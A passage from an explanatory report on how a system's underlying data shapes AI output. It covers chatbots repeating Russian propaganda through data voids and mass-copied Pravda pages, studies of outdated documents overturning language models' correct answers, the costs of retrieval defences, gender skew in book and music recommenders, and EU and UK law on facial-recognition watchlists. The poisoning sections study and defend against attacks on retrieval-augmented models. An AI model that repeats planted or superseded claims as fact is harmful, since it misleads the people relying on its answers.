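- Demos, a British think tank, used claims from a fake human rights organisation that the late head of the Wagner Group founded. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers treated the organisation's material as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed it. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, gives the sample as 3,000 answers. OpenAI objected that the model Demos tested had since been retired and had never powered the public ChatGPT.
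- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard of recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims. Six chatbots clearly refuted about three-quarters of them.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large both repeated the contested claim in about 70% of their answers.

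| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counts as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims, asked neutrally, leadingly and maliciously | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, via Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet, in three languages | 3,000 | Treating the outlet as legitimate or endorsing its claims | 17% |
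| NPR | 15 claims, asked neutrally and leadingly | 180 | Anything short of a clear refutation | About 25% |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |

GDI's high rate includes answers that identified the Russian source and included a warning that nobody had confirmed the claim. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers. Those shares are still high for recent models. Mistral also gave inconsistent answers when asked eight times whether Russia had captured a certain village. Some were an unqualified yes, and others were that there was no evidence.

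The data-void explanation has held up well, and the danger lies mostly in obscure questions. For most people, the relevant comparison is with an ordinary search. NPR found that chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse than the links.

### Machine-written text

Producing documents in bulk used to require many writers. NPR reports that propagandists now use generative AI to publish more, and that at least one pro-Kremlin site has increased its output. The leaked Russian plans included about 200,000 web pages for Germany alone. Most machine-written text is not propaganda, but a careless error in it can also spread across many pages.

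Damaged documents are not necessarily retrieved in proportion to their number. In the mixed test of Yang and colleagues, they made up 92% of the collection but 79% of what the retriever selected, so the retriever somewhat favoured the undamaged ones. The experiment can't show whether retrievers favour machine-written text over human writing, because a language model wrote both the true and the false documents. Testing that would require human and machine versions of the same passage to compete for the same query.

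It seems clear that copies can crowd out other sources. If 50 pages repeat one claim in slightly different words, they may fill all five places in the search results for a query, and the model will receive what looks like agreement between five sources.

### Documents that used to be true

A knowledge base can contain outdated documents without anyone having planted them. These documents were accurate when written, often come from reputable sources, and stay in the collection until someone removes them. Overruled judgments and retracted papers pose a similar problem because their text may stay the same when their status changes.

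A retriever that matches documents to a question by meaning cannot detect whether a document is false or outdated. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often outdated documents do harm. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to federal agencies for four decades. Another was the withdrawal of advice to give beta-blockers routinely to heart attack patients whose hearts still pump normally.

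The researchers asked each model the question without documents, then gave it one outdated document and counted how many of its correct answers became wrong. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers became wrong, as did 37% of a Qwen model's. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the researchers added an instruction, similar to that in an ordinary RAG prompt, to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

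When models were told to follow the document, the rate ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and all four fields. The models were most resistant on software questions and least resistant on medical ones. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was no safer. One outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right. If that test also told the model to follow the document, the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

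Showing dates helped only a little. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers gave the models the same old document with two different supposed current dates, one when the advice was still valid and one after it had been superseded. Four models barely adjusted their answers. But when the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

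Ahmed and colleagues see this as a failure to judge which evidence deserves trust. That is partly right, but a model can't determine from the date on a 2015 guideline whether it is still in force or was withdrawn in 2024.

### What the defences cost

Every defence that removes documents also removes some true ones. This matters more when nothing else in the collection answers the question.

Vetting sources is the most obvious approach. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* reports that filtering with the company's own data "completely eliminated" false claims from a set of answers. NewsGuard sells that data, and its filters would presumably do worse on claims it had not yet catalogued. In a small test by GDI, a list of 191 banned sites cut the number of answers that drew on them from 30 of 34 to one, but Claude agreed with the false claim in 10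 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit. Still, a widespread claim can arrive from a site that isn't on the list, and even a reputable site may repeat it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda pages among Wikipedia's sources.

A list of approved sources is stricter and excludes far more material. Mike Caulfield, an expert on online literacy, told NPR of conspiracy theories that only a Turkish page had debunked. A list of well-known English-language outlets would exclude that page. Approved sources may also be inaccessible. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) notes that much prominent Western journalism is behind paywalls and that most major outlets block AI companies' crawlers, while state media is free to read.

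Filtering can also leave a model with no useful documents. Fasolino's model could answer 83.7% of questions correctly without documents, but it declined to answer any when given irrelevant documents. Declining is better than giving a false answer about an obscure political claim, but it has no benefit when the model could have answered the question by itself.

**Provenance records** list who published a document and where its content came from. They would be particularly useful against the Pravda network, whose articles are mostly copies, because a system could trace 50 articles to their origin and treat them as one source. But most of the web has no such records, so a system that required them would lose old pages and small publishers first. Records also help readers only if the answer shows them accurately. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the listed sources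 did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

**Comparing documents** works when accurate ones are available, as they were in the mixed test. It fails if the system counts copies as independent sources, or if only false documents are available. A rule that at least two sources must agree would also exclude a true report that appeared in only one. In a company's knowledge base, that rule could exclude most of the content, because a well-kept manual covers each procedure once. A later section covers comparison methods that have formal guarantees.

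Expiry dates deal with outdated documents, and the experiment with stated time limits suggests that large models can use them very well, but somebody has to supply them. Automatic cut-offs take less work but are less precise. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 documents are out of date, and 400 of those are among the 4,000 that nobody has reviewed for two years. Deleting all 4,000 would remove most of the outdated documents, along with 3,600 that are still current.

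Ranking newer documents higher loses less coverage than deleting older ones. When Ahmed and colleagues did this with one current and two outdated documents, the share of correct answers that the models abandoned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move the outdated documents up the ranking. Linking each version of a document to its replacement seems better. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites VersionRAG, a system that does this and correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

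Adding reliable documents is the one defence that increases coverage. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill data voids in advance. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also lends support to adding reliable documents. But this defence is slow, because a fact-checker has to notice a false claim, investigate it and publish the result. Until then, the false articles may be the only ones a retriever can find.

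## How much of a recommender's skew comes from its catalogue?

An online bookshop may recommend mostly books by men because its catalogue contains mostly books by men, because its customers have mostly chosen them before, or because its algorithm ranks them higher. Comparing the share of books by women in the catalogue, in customers' past choices and in the recommendations shows roughly how much each cause contributes.

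### Dividing up the skew

Suppose women wrote 30% of the books in a catalogue, 25% of the books its users have read and 20% of the books it recommends. Women's share of recommendations is then 10 percentage points below their share of the catalogue. Half of that gap appears when users choose what to read and half when the algorithm ranks the books. Compared with an even split, the gap is 30 points, 20 of which are already present in the catalogue. The average book by a man gets about 1.7 times as many recommendations as the average book by a woman (80/70 divided by 20/30).

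Odds work better than percentage points for predicting what a change would achieve. The odds that a book is by a woman fall from 30:70 (0.43) in the catalogue to 25:75 (0.33) among the books people read and 20:80 (0.25) among the recommendations. Users' choices therefore multiply the odds by about 0.78, and the algorithm multiplies them by 0.75. If the catalogue were evenly split and both factors stayed the same, the odds would be 1 × 0.78 × 0.75, or 0.58, and about 37% of the recommendations would be books by women. If instead the catalogue stayed the same and the algorithm matched what people read, the share would be 25%.

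This division shows where a gap appears but does not prove what caused it. Users choose partly from what earlier recommendations showed them, and publishers commission more of what sold, so some of the algorithm's influence may be counted under the other two stages. If a language model ranks the items, its training may also skew the results. An operator could estimate the model's own skew by giving it a balanced list of candidates and no user history.

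### Authors' gender in book recommendations

Real figures differ considerably from the invented ones. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (Ekstrand and Kluver, 2021) studied collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the choices of people with similar histories. Ekstrand and Kluver used public records from Amazon, the reading community BookCrossing and the book site Goodreads, and took authors' gender from library records. For each site, they picked 1,000 users and had several algorithms recommend 50 books to each user.

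The table shows women's share at each stage when the algorithms used only whether someone had rated or shelved a book, not the star ratings. All the figures come from Ekstrand and Kluver's August 2019 preprint and may differ slightly from those in the journal version.

| Site | Books that users had rated or shelved | Average user's profile | Recommendations, range across four algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
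| Amazon | 30.6% | 39.4% | 36.5–40.1% |
| BookCrossing | 40.7% | 41.0% | 39.3–45.4% |
| Goodreads | 37.7% | 44.8% | 42.2–49.1% |

Readers on Amazon and Goodreads chose women's books more often than they would have by picking at random from the catalogue. The algorithms then changed the average share of women's books by less than five points, sometimes towards women and sometimes towards men. Most of the distance from an even split was therefore already in the catalogue. Women wrote only 22.7% of the Library of Congress books whose authors' gender is known, although that collection includes many books from periods when few women published.

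These shares cover only the books whose author's gender the researchers could identify, about 29% of the Amazon books and 35% of the Goodreads books. The researchers don't know whether the rest are more often by men or by women.

The averages also conceal how differently the algorithms treated individual readers. Ekstrand and Kluver fitted this equation for each algorithm:

log-odds of a woman author in the recommendations = b + s × log-odds in the user's profile + a remainder

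An algorithm that follows profiles exactly has a slope of s = 1 and b = 0. If s is 0.5 and b is 0, a reader whose profile is 80% women gets recommendations that are 67% women, and one whose profile is 20% women gets 33%. Most of the algorithms in the table had a slope above 0.5. When the algorithms used star ratings instead, the slopes were smaller and b was negative, so a reader with a balanced profile would be recommended more men than women.

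The most extreme case was an algorithm that hardly personalised its recommendations when given BookCrossing's star ratings. Its 50,000 recommendations contained only 69 different books, and about 29% of them were by women. For another algorithm with the same catalogue and readers, the figure was 43%. So a poor algorithm can add a large skew of its own, even though the better ones added little.

### Artists' gender in music streaming

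The equivalent study of music found a larger imbalance in what people choose. Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer (2020), in *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, analysed 30 days of listening on Spotify, where two of the three worked. When users picked the music themselves, 21.75% of streams were of a female artist or a mixed-gender group. The share was 23.55% when an editor or algorithm picked it, so recommendation slightly reduced the skew.

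This comparison measures exposure by streams, which count only if someone plays a track for at least 30 seconds, so it does not show how often Spotify offered tracks by women that users skipped. It also does not separate algorithms' recommendations from those of human editors, who may have deliberately promoted women.

Bauer and Ferraro (2021), in *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists*, report that a widely used algorithm is more likely to pick music by men. The two findings are compatible because a commercial service combines many models and playlists, and one algorithm tested alone may behave quite differently from the whole service.

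Spotify's catalogue is harder to measure than its streams because a few hits dominate listening. Epps-Darling and her co-authors had professional curators label 1,330 artists from six levels of popularity. Women, non-binary artists and mixed groups were more common among beginners than at the middle levels, and solo women became more common again among the superstars. The curators could find no information on at least 300 other artists, so the figures for obscure artists are uncertain. If those figures are right, the imbalance comes partly from a shortage of women who upload music and partly arises later, as artists try to build an audience.

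The share of streams that included a woman also varied widely by genre: about 40% for pop, about 8% for metal and 5% for rap and hip hop. A service's overall share could therefore rise if its users switched from metal to pop, without the service treating any artist differently.

### Vaccine misinformation on Amazon

Some items do harm just by being in the catalogue. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (Juneja and Mitra, 2021) describes two audits of Amazon. In May 2020, the researchers ran 48 vaccine-related searches every day for 15 days, sorting the results in five ways. In August they repeated the searches with accounts that had built up a history. The two audits produced 4,997 different products, including books, clothing and dietary supplements, which the researchers and paid workers judged one by one.

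In the May audit, 10.47% of search results promoted health misinformation and 8.99% debunked it. Recommendations on product pages were more skewed, with 12.95% promoting misinformation and 1.99% debunking it. These percentages count a product each time it appeared on screen, so they do not give the share of misinformative products in the catalogue.

Juneja and Mitra separated the selection of products from their order. Each product scores 1 if it promotes misinformation, −1 if it debunks it and 0 otherwise. The calculation has three steps:

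1. Average the scores of all the results. This is the input bias.
2. Take the average score down to each rank (the first result, the first two, the first three and so on), and average those averages. This is the output bias, which gives more weight to results near the top.
3. Subtract the input bias from the output bias to get the ranking bias.

A page that lists one promoting, one neutral and one debunking product, in that order, has an input bias of 0. The averages down to each rank are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the output bias and the ranking bias are both 0.5. In reverse order the ranking bias would be −0.5.

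Amazon tended to rank misinformative products above debunking ones, especially when the researchers sorted by customer reviews or by lowest price. The algorithm did not necessarily cause this. It has little influence over the order of a list sorted by price, so the most likely explanation is that the misinformative products were cheap. Input bias is an imperfect measure of the catalogue, because Amazon's software had already chosen which products to return.

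For the August audit, the researchers used bots to run 40 accounts for a week. Accounts that clicked on misinformative books saw more misinformation in their recommendations than accounts that clicked on neutral or debunking books. Clicks did not personalise search results sorted by reviews, lowest price or newest arrivals.

Oddly, homepages showed more misinformation after an account had only clicked on the book than after it had also added the book to its basket. Juneja and Mitra conclude that Amazon pushes users harder before they show an intention to buy. Another explanation may be that adding something to the basket brings up an extra type of homepage recommendation, so the other types could take up a smaller share of the page.

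These results are more than six years old. Amazon's stock and algorithms have presumably changed since, so the percentages don't reliably show what a shopper would see today.

### Machine-made music and books

Generative AI lets people add items to a catalogue far faster than anyone can listen to or read them. In October 2026, the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Yet these tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

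The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated. The tracks Deezer detects make up half of one day's uploads but a smaller share of the catalogue, which also holds decades of older music. Deezer also removes these tracks from its recommendations, which partly explains their small audience.

Services that do not exclude AI-generated tracks may give them more exposure. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users surveyed thought they had none. The 57% figure includes people with only one such track, and Deezer sells its detection software, so it has an interest in showing that people need it. But the new users who had these tracks had evidently come across AI music somewhere.

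Books show a similar gap. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) estimates that monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel ran previews of 48,193 titles through an AI detector and found that the share of new titles with AI text rose from about zero in 2022 to more than 60% during 2025. Books with AI text averaged 5.9 customer ratings, compared with 81.9 for the others. These figures imply that books with AI text made up about 30% of the sample but received 3% of the ratings.

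AI books are newer, so they have had less time to collect ratings. After adjusting for this and for the type of book, Reimers and Waldfogel still find a difference of 61%. Most of it arises because inexperienced and less successful authors are more likely to use AI.

The gap is narrower in self-published genre fiction. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), books with more than 25% AI text make up 20% of titles, 12.1% of sales and 10% of the titles in the top 5% by sales. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), estimates of how common AI books are depend on detectors whose accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

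Whether these books hurt human authors is less clear. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors active before 2023 have kept publishing and that AI books slightly increased the overall benefit to readers. But authors can keep publishing while their sales fall, and AI books have 12% of sales, so they must be taking at least some readers from other books.

### What would a fair share be?

Whether a recommender is skewed depends on the baseline. Some people favour comparing its recommendations with the catalogue, others with the population or with users' demand, and the same system can be skewed by one baseline and not by another. On Goodreads, books by women made up 49.1% of one algorithm's recommendations, which is well above women's share of the catalogue, somewhat above their share of the average user profile and about equal to their share of the population.

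The argument for using the catalogue as the baseline is that a platform should treat every item alike and cannot be blamed for what people submit. If women wrote 30% of the books, equal treatment would give them about 30% of the slots. Machine-made music is a serious problem for this view because anyone could increase their fair share by uploading more. If half the tracks delivered to a service were AI-generated, the service would eventually have to give AI tracks a very large share of its recommendations.

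Supporters of a population baseline reply that the catalogue is the result of unfair treatment. Epps-Darling and colleagues compare women's share of streams with their share of society, and cite barriers that women in music report, such as a lack of connections and uncomfortable studio cultures. A catalogue baseline would treat the effects of those barriers as neutral. But giving women half the slots when they wrote 30% of the books means recommending the average woman's book 2.3 times as often as the average man's. Some readers would get worse recommendations, and the men who lose exposure may not have benefited from the barriers.

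Under a demand baseline, a recommender should reflect what each user has chosen, which researchers call calibration. This keeps recommendations close to users' tastes and usually reduces accuracy less than other baselines do. But past choices depend on past exposure, so a calibrated system can preserve a skew that earlier recommendations or advertising created.

Ekstrand and Kluver decline to pick a baseline because they cannot tell from their data what the right distribution would be. That is reasonable, but demand is the best of the three baselines for judging the algorithm alone, because it isolates the skew that the ranking adds. Measurement cannot settle whether a platform should also compensate for its catalogue or its users, because that is a question of values.

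None of the three is suitable for harmful items. A recommender should not show vaccine misinformation in proportion to its share of the catalogue, and matching demand would send the most misinformation to the people who already click on it.

### Re-ranking, adding and removing

Re-ranking reorders the algorithm's list to meet a target, like the fair ranking of retrieved passages described earlier. Ekstrand and Kluver tried a simple version that goes down the list and skips any book that would move the balance further from the target. They hid one book that each user had rated and measured how near the top of the list it came. For the algorithms in the table, aiming for equal numbers of books by men and women lowered this accuracy score by about 2–8%. Matching the gender balance in each user's own profile lowered it by about 4% at most, and in one case improved it slightly.

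These losses seem small, but the test measures only how well a system finds books that people had already chosen. It can't show whether they would have enjoyed an unfamiliar author, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

Re-ranking could have a larger effect over time, because what people read today affects what the system recommends tomorrow. *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) combines re-ranking with a simulation of this feedback. The numbers from the invented bookshop can illustrate a simple version. Suppose 40% of reading comes from recommendations, and readers choose the rest themselves, with 25% of those books written by women. If the algorithm always gives women four-fifths of their share of recent reading, women's share of reading settles at about 22%, and their share of recommendations falls from 20% to about 18%. If the shop re-ranks so that women get 30% of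 recommendations, their share of reading rises to 27%.

The loop in this example levels off because readers still make most of their own choices. If all reading came from recommendations, women's share would fall by a fifth in every round. The example also assumes that people read whatever the system recommends. Epps-Darling and her co-authors found that Spotify users whose recommended playlists included more women also chose more women themselves, which would fit the idea that recommendations influence choices. But they stress that this does not prove the recommendations caused those choices, and users who already liked female artists would probably be recommended more of them.

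Widening the catalogue addresses the largest gap in the book data, but doing so is slow, and a collaborative filter can't do much with a book that nobody has rated yet. The music study suggests that new artists also need help to reach the middle levels. Adding items indiscriminately achieves little. For example, Reimers and Waldfogel report that the influx of AI books did not improve the 200 most popular new titles in each category and month.

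The obvious remedy for harmful items is to remove them, and platforms can do this quickly. Juneja and Mitra note that Amazon took down a million fake coronavirus products after media reports. Removal works less well when a platform uses popularity to decide what to delete. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). Deleting unplayed tracks makes sense if most of them are machine-made, but the rule could also remove music by human beginners, among whom women seem to be better represented than at the middle levels.

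A platform can also keep an item but stop recommending it, as Deezer does with AI-generated tracks. This suits items that some users may have good reason to look for, such as an anti-vaccine book a researcher needs. Doing this would not have been enough on Amazon in 2020, because much of the misinformation appeared in ordinary search results.

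## Do laws and standards cover the database?

Most rules for these systems cover how a developer builds the model or whether an individual record is correct. Few cover the database's size or which groups are in it.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) includes the database in its definition of a face-search system. Under Article 3, a remote biometric identification system identifies people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a "reference database". According to Recital 17, this definition applies whatever technology the system uses.

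The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists these systems as high-risk but excludes one-to-one checks. The same matcher is therefore high-risk when it searches a gallery, but not when it only confirms that a traveller is the person in the passport.

The Act divides its duties between providers, roughly the companies that develop or sell a system, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

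| Provision | What it covers | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Tools that build or expand face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Anyone who supplies or uses them | February 2025 |
| Article 5 | Live face searches by police in public places | Police | February 2025 |
| Article 10 | Data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system | Provider | December 2027 |
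| Article 26 | Input data that the deployer controls | Deployer | December 2027 |
| Articles 53 and 55 | General-purpose models | Provider of the model | August 2025 |

The first date comes from *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in July delayed them by 16 months for uses such as law enforcement. For now, only the bans in Article 5 affect face databases.

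The scraping ban covers how the pictures were collected, not who is in them or whether the names are right. It is also open to dispute whether the ban applies to someone who only searches a scraped database. The US company Clearview AI built its database by scraping billions of photographs. A police force that only searched it could argue that searching neither creates nor expands a database. A critic could reply that such a service keeps adding pictures, so anyone who searches it is using a system that expands a database. The force's argument fits the wording better, but the reply is closer to the ban's purpose.

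Article 5 also bans live face searches by police in public, except for purposes such as finding a kidnap victim or a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, police must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, and may use it only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. According to one of the Act's recitals, the database of people "should be appropriate for each use case". This is the closest the Act comes to regulating what a watchlist contains, but a recital only helps courts interpret the articles, and the Act does not define "appropriate".

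### Is a gallery "testing data" or "input data"?

Article 10 requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. On a narrow reading, this requirement does not cover a police gallery, because nobody trains the model on the gallery and the provider usually finishes testing before the police load it.

A broader reading relies on the requirement that the data take account of the setting in which customers will use the system. A provider that tests only with a balanced gallery and then sells to forces whose lists consist mostly of men from one group has arguably not tested for that setting. This reading seems right, but it would only oblige the provider to test with a realistic gallery, and the galleries the forces actually use would remain unregulated.

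Article 26 could go further, because it requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce its output. Read literally, this definition includes the gallery, because a match depends on the stored photograph as much as on the probe.

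The literal reading, under which Article 26 covers the gallery, seems better because otherwise a force with live cameras would have little to check except the quality of the video. One objection is that the Act already has a term for the gallery, "reference database", and Article 26 doesn't use it. "Representative" is also an odd requirement for a watchlist, because a list of wanted people cannot represent the public, and adding innocent people to balance it would only expose them to false matches. Courts are unlikely to settle the question soon, since the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

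A deployer needs to know the ethnicity of the people in a gallery to check whether its composition causes unequal errors, and ethnicity is sensitive data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, so these checks may become easier.

### Chatbots and recommenders

The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, separately from the systems that companies build with it. The provider must document the model, give information to those companies and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. But the provider usually doesn't see a customer's knowledge base, and none of these duties requires the provider to check it.

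The company that builds the chatbot is responsible for the system, but its duties depend on what the chatbot is for. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act, lists chatbots among the systems with transparency obligations. A shop must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, but this duty doesn't require it to keep the machine's documents current. If a company used a similar system to screen job applicants, the system would be high-risk, and Article 26 would eventually apply. The passages that the retriever puts into the prompt would then clearly be input data. It is less clear whether the rest of the collection would count, although the retriever can only choose from that collection.

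Most recommender systems are not high-risk under the Act either. A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain serious risks from their services, including their recommender systems. For a platform like Amazon, this requirement covers the whole system, so it could apply to both the ranking of harmful products and their presence in the catalogue.

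### Correcting and erasing records

Data protection law covers the records in the database. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, an organisation must take every reasonable step to correct or erase personal data that is inaccurate for its purpose. People can demand correction and, in many cases, erasure. They can also demand that the organisation restrict its use of disputed data while it checks the facts. If Danielle Horan had known about her entry on the Facewatch list, she could have asked the company to suspend it while the shop checked its till records. The law allows exceptions, for example to protect other people's rights.

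The law judges accuracy by purpose, and the purpose of a shop watchlist is to identify people who have stolen or been violent. An entry about someone who paid is inaccurate for that purpose even if, as a watchlist operator might fairly reply, it accurately records what a shop alleged.

British police have their own version of these rules in the Data Protection Act 2018. They must, as far as possible, distinguish facts from personal assessments, and suspects from convicted people, victims and witnesses. The Gangs Matrix did not clearly separate these groups of people. Police may process sensitive data such as face templates only when it is strictly necessary. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* objects that a recent law weakened the safeguards on police use of data, including logging requirements. Enforcement has been a problem for longer, and police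 have continued to store custody photographs despite the 2012 ruling.

The same rights apply to personal data in a knowledge base. If a document falsely states that someone has a conviction, the operator has to correct or delete it, along with the passages extracted from it, their vectors and any saved copies. The model may still repeat the claim if the claim was in its training data or appears on another website it retrieves. Many of the documents discussed earlier, such as outdated medical guidelines, contain no personal data, so this law does not apply to them.

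The GDPR has no accuracy rule for a list as a whole. If a watchlist names 10,000 people who all committed the recorded offences, every entry is accurate, even if 90% of the people belong to one group. An objection to that imbalance would have to rely on the GDPR's more general requirement of fairness.

In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 gives people rights over federal records, but the FBI's face database is largely exempt. The exemption comes from a 2017 Justice Department rule on the FBI's Next Generation Identification system, which holds fingerprints and face photographs. Under the rule, people cannot use the Act to see or correct their records in the system or to sue over violations, and the Act no longer requires the FBI to keep those records accurate and complete enough to be fair. The department argued that investigators cannot know in advance which information will prove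 accurate or relevant. This is reasonable for an unconfirmed tip but much less so for a photograph from a dismissed case, because someone can check how the case ended. Separate regulations still let people request their FBI criminal record and challenge mistakes in it.

The Privacy Act does not cover shops, and the Rite Aid order binds only Rite Aid. Someone wrongly arrested in the United States therefore has little legal means to challenge the database and may have to challenge the arrest instead, as in the Kentucky case.

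### Who may be put on a police watchlist?

The leading British judgment is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live cameras in 2017 and 2018. The court ruled that the legal framework left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist.

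The force's documents allowed lists to include suspects, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The court accepted the first three categories as objective, but the fourth could cover anyone who interested the police.

The judges also quoted a government code of practice that explicitly covers the "reference database". Under the code, operators of surveillance cameras should have a clear policy on whom to include, keep entries no longer than necessary, and regularly assess whether data from other sources is fit for purpose. These rules are sensible but weak, because although police must have regard to the code, breaking it does not by itself make them liable, and the commissioner overseeing it had no enforcement powers.

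Bridges also won on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect different groups. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had never properly checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, but the court ruled that commercial secrecy did not excuse the force from its duty. Having an officer review each match did not excuse it either, because people also make mistakes and the duty concerns what the force must find out before it acts.

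An officer had analysed 290 alerts to try to show that there was no bias. About 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% of those for men. A number of the false alerts for women came from two faces on the watchlist with features so generic that they matched many people. A list with few wanted women on it would also produce few true alerts for women, so the percentages do not show that the software misidentified women more often. The court rejected the analysis because the force did not know how many people from each group had passed the cameras.

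The two faces suggest that part of the problem lay in the watchlist. Testing the algorithm in a laboratory is not enough to meet the equality duty. A force could argue that it is, because the ruling on equality concerns the software, but the court described the duty as applying to any policy that looks neutral but may affect some groups more than others. It also required reasonable steps to find out whether a policy does so. Mansfield's method for estimating errors on a particular watchlist seems to be such a step.

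### The 2026 challenge to London's policy

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the next major challenge, against the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024, and lost. Police had mistaken Thompson for a man on the watchlist. The judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) identifies that man as Thompson's brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The force had already agreed to pay Thompson a settlement over its earlier policy.

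The new policy allows three uses of live cameras: at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and infrastructure, and when specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Each use has its own rules about who may be included in the database. At a crime hotspot, for example, police can look for people suspected of the types of offence common there and anyone wanted by the courts. The judges found these rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

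This answers the question in *Bridges* about who may be on the list, but it barely addresses how the list affects errors. The force used watchlists of about 10,000 to 17,000 names in 2023 and 2024. Lists of this size would be hard to reconcile with the EU's requirement that live searches target specific people. At a threshold of 0.6, the National Physical Laboratory estimated a false match rate of 1 in 60,000 for a list of 1,000 names and 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000. For a list of 17,000 with the same mix, the rate would be about 1 in 3,500.

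Actual results were better, with one false alert for every 33,435 faces from January to early September 2024. The force raised its threshold to 0.64 in July 2024. It recorded no false alerts in the last months of that year, and 12 between January and early October 2025.

The court did not examine whether errors differed between groups. A senior officer said that the laboratory had found no significant differences by sex or race, and nobody disputed this. The judges noted that nobody had referred them to the text of the laboratory's report, in which at most seven people had a false alert at the 0.6 setting. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants did not develop their concerns about ethnic minorities into a separate challenge. They also brought no claim under the equality duty, so the ruling does not change that part of *Bridges*.

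It also leaves open whether the force reused watchlists, which the force is supposed to delete within 24 hours. The judges agreed that the identically sized lists were not easy to explain, but they could not rule on the issue because the claimants had not made it part of their case. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) also finds that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that an appeal would follow.

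### The regulator and the planned law

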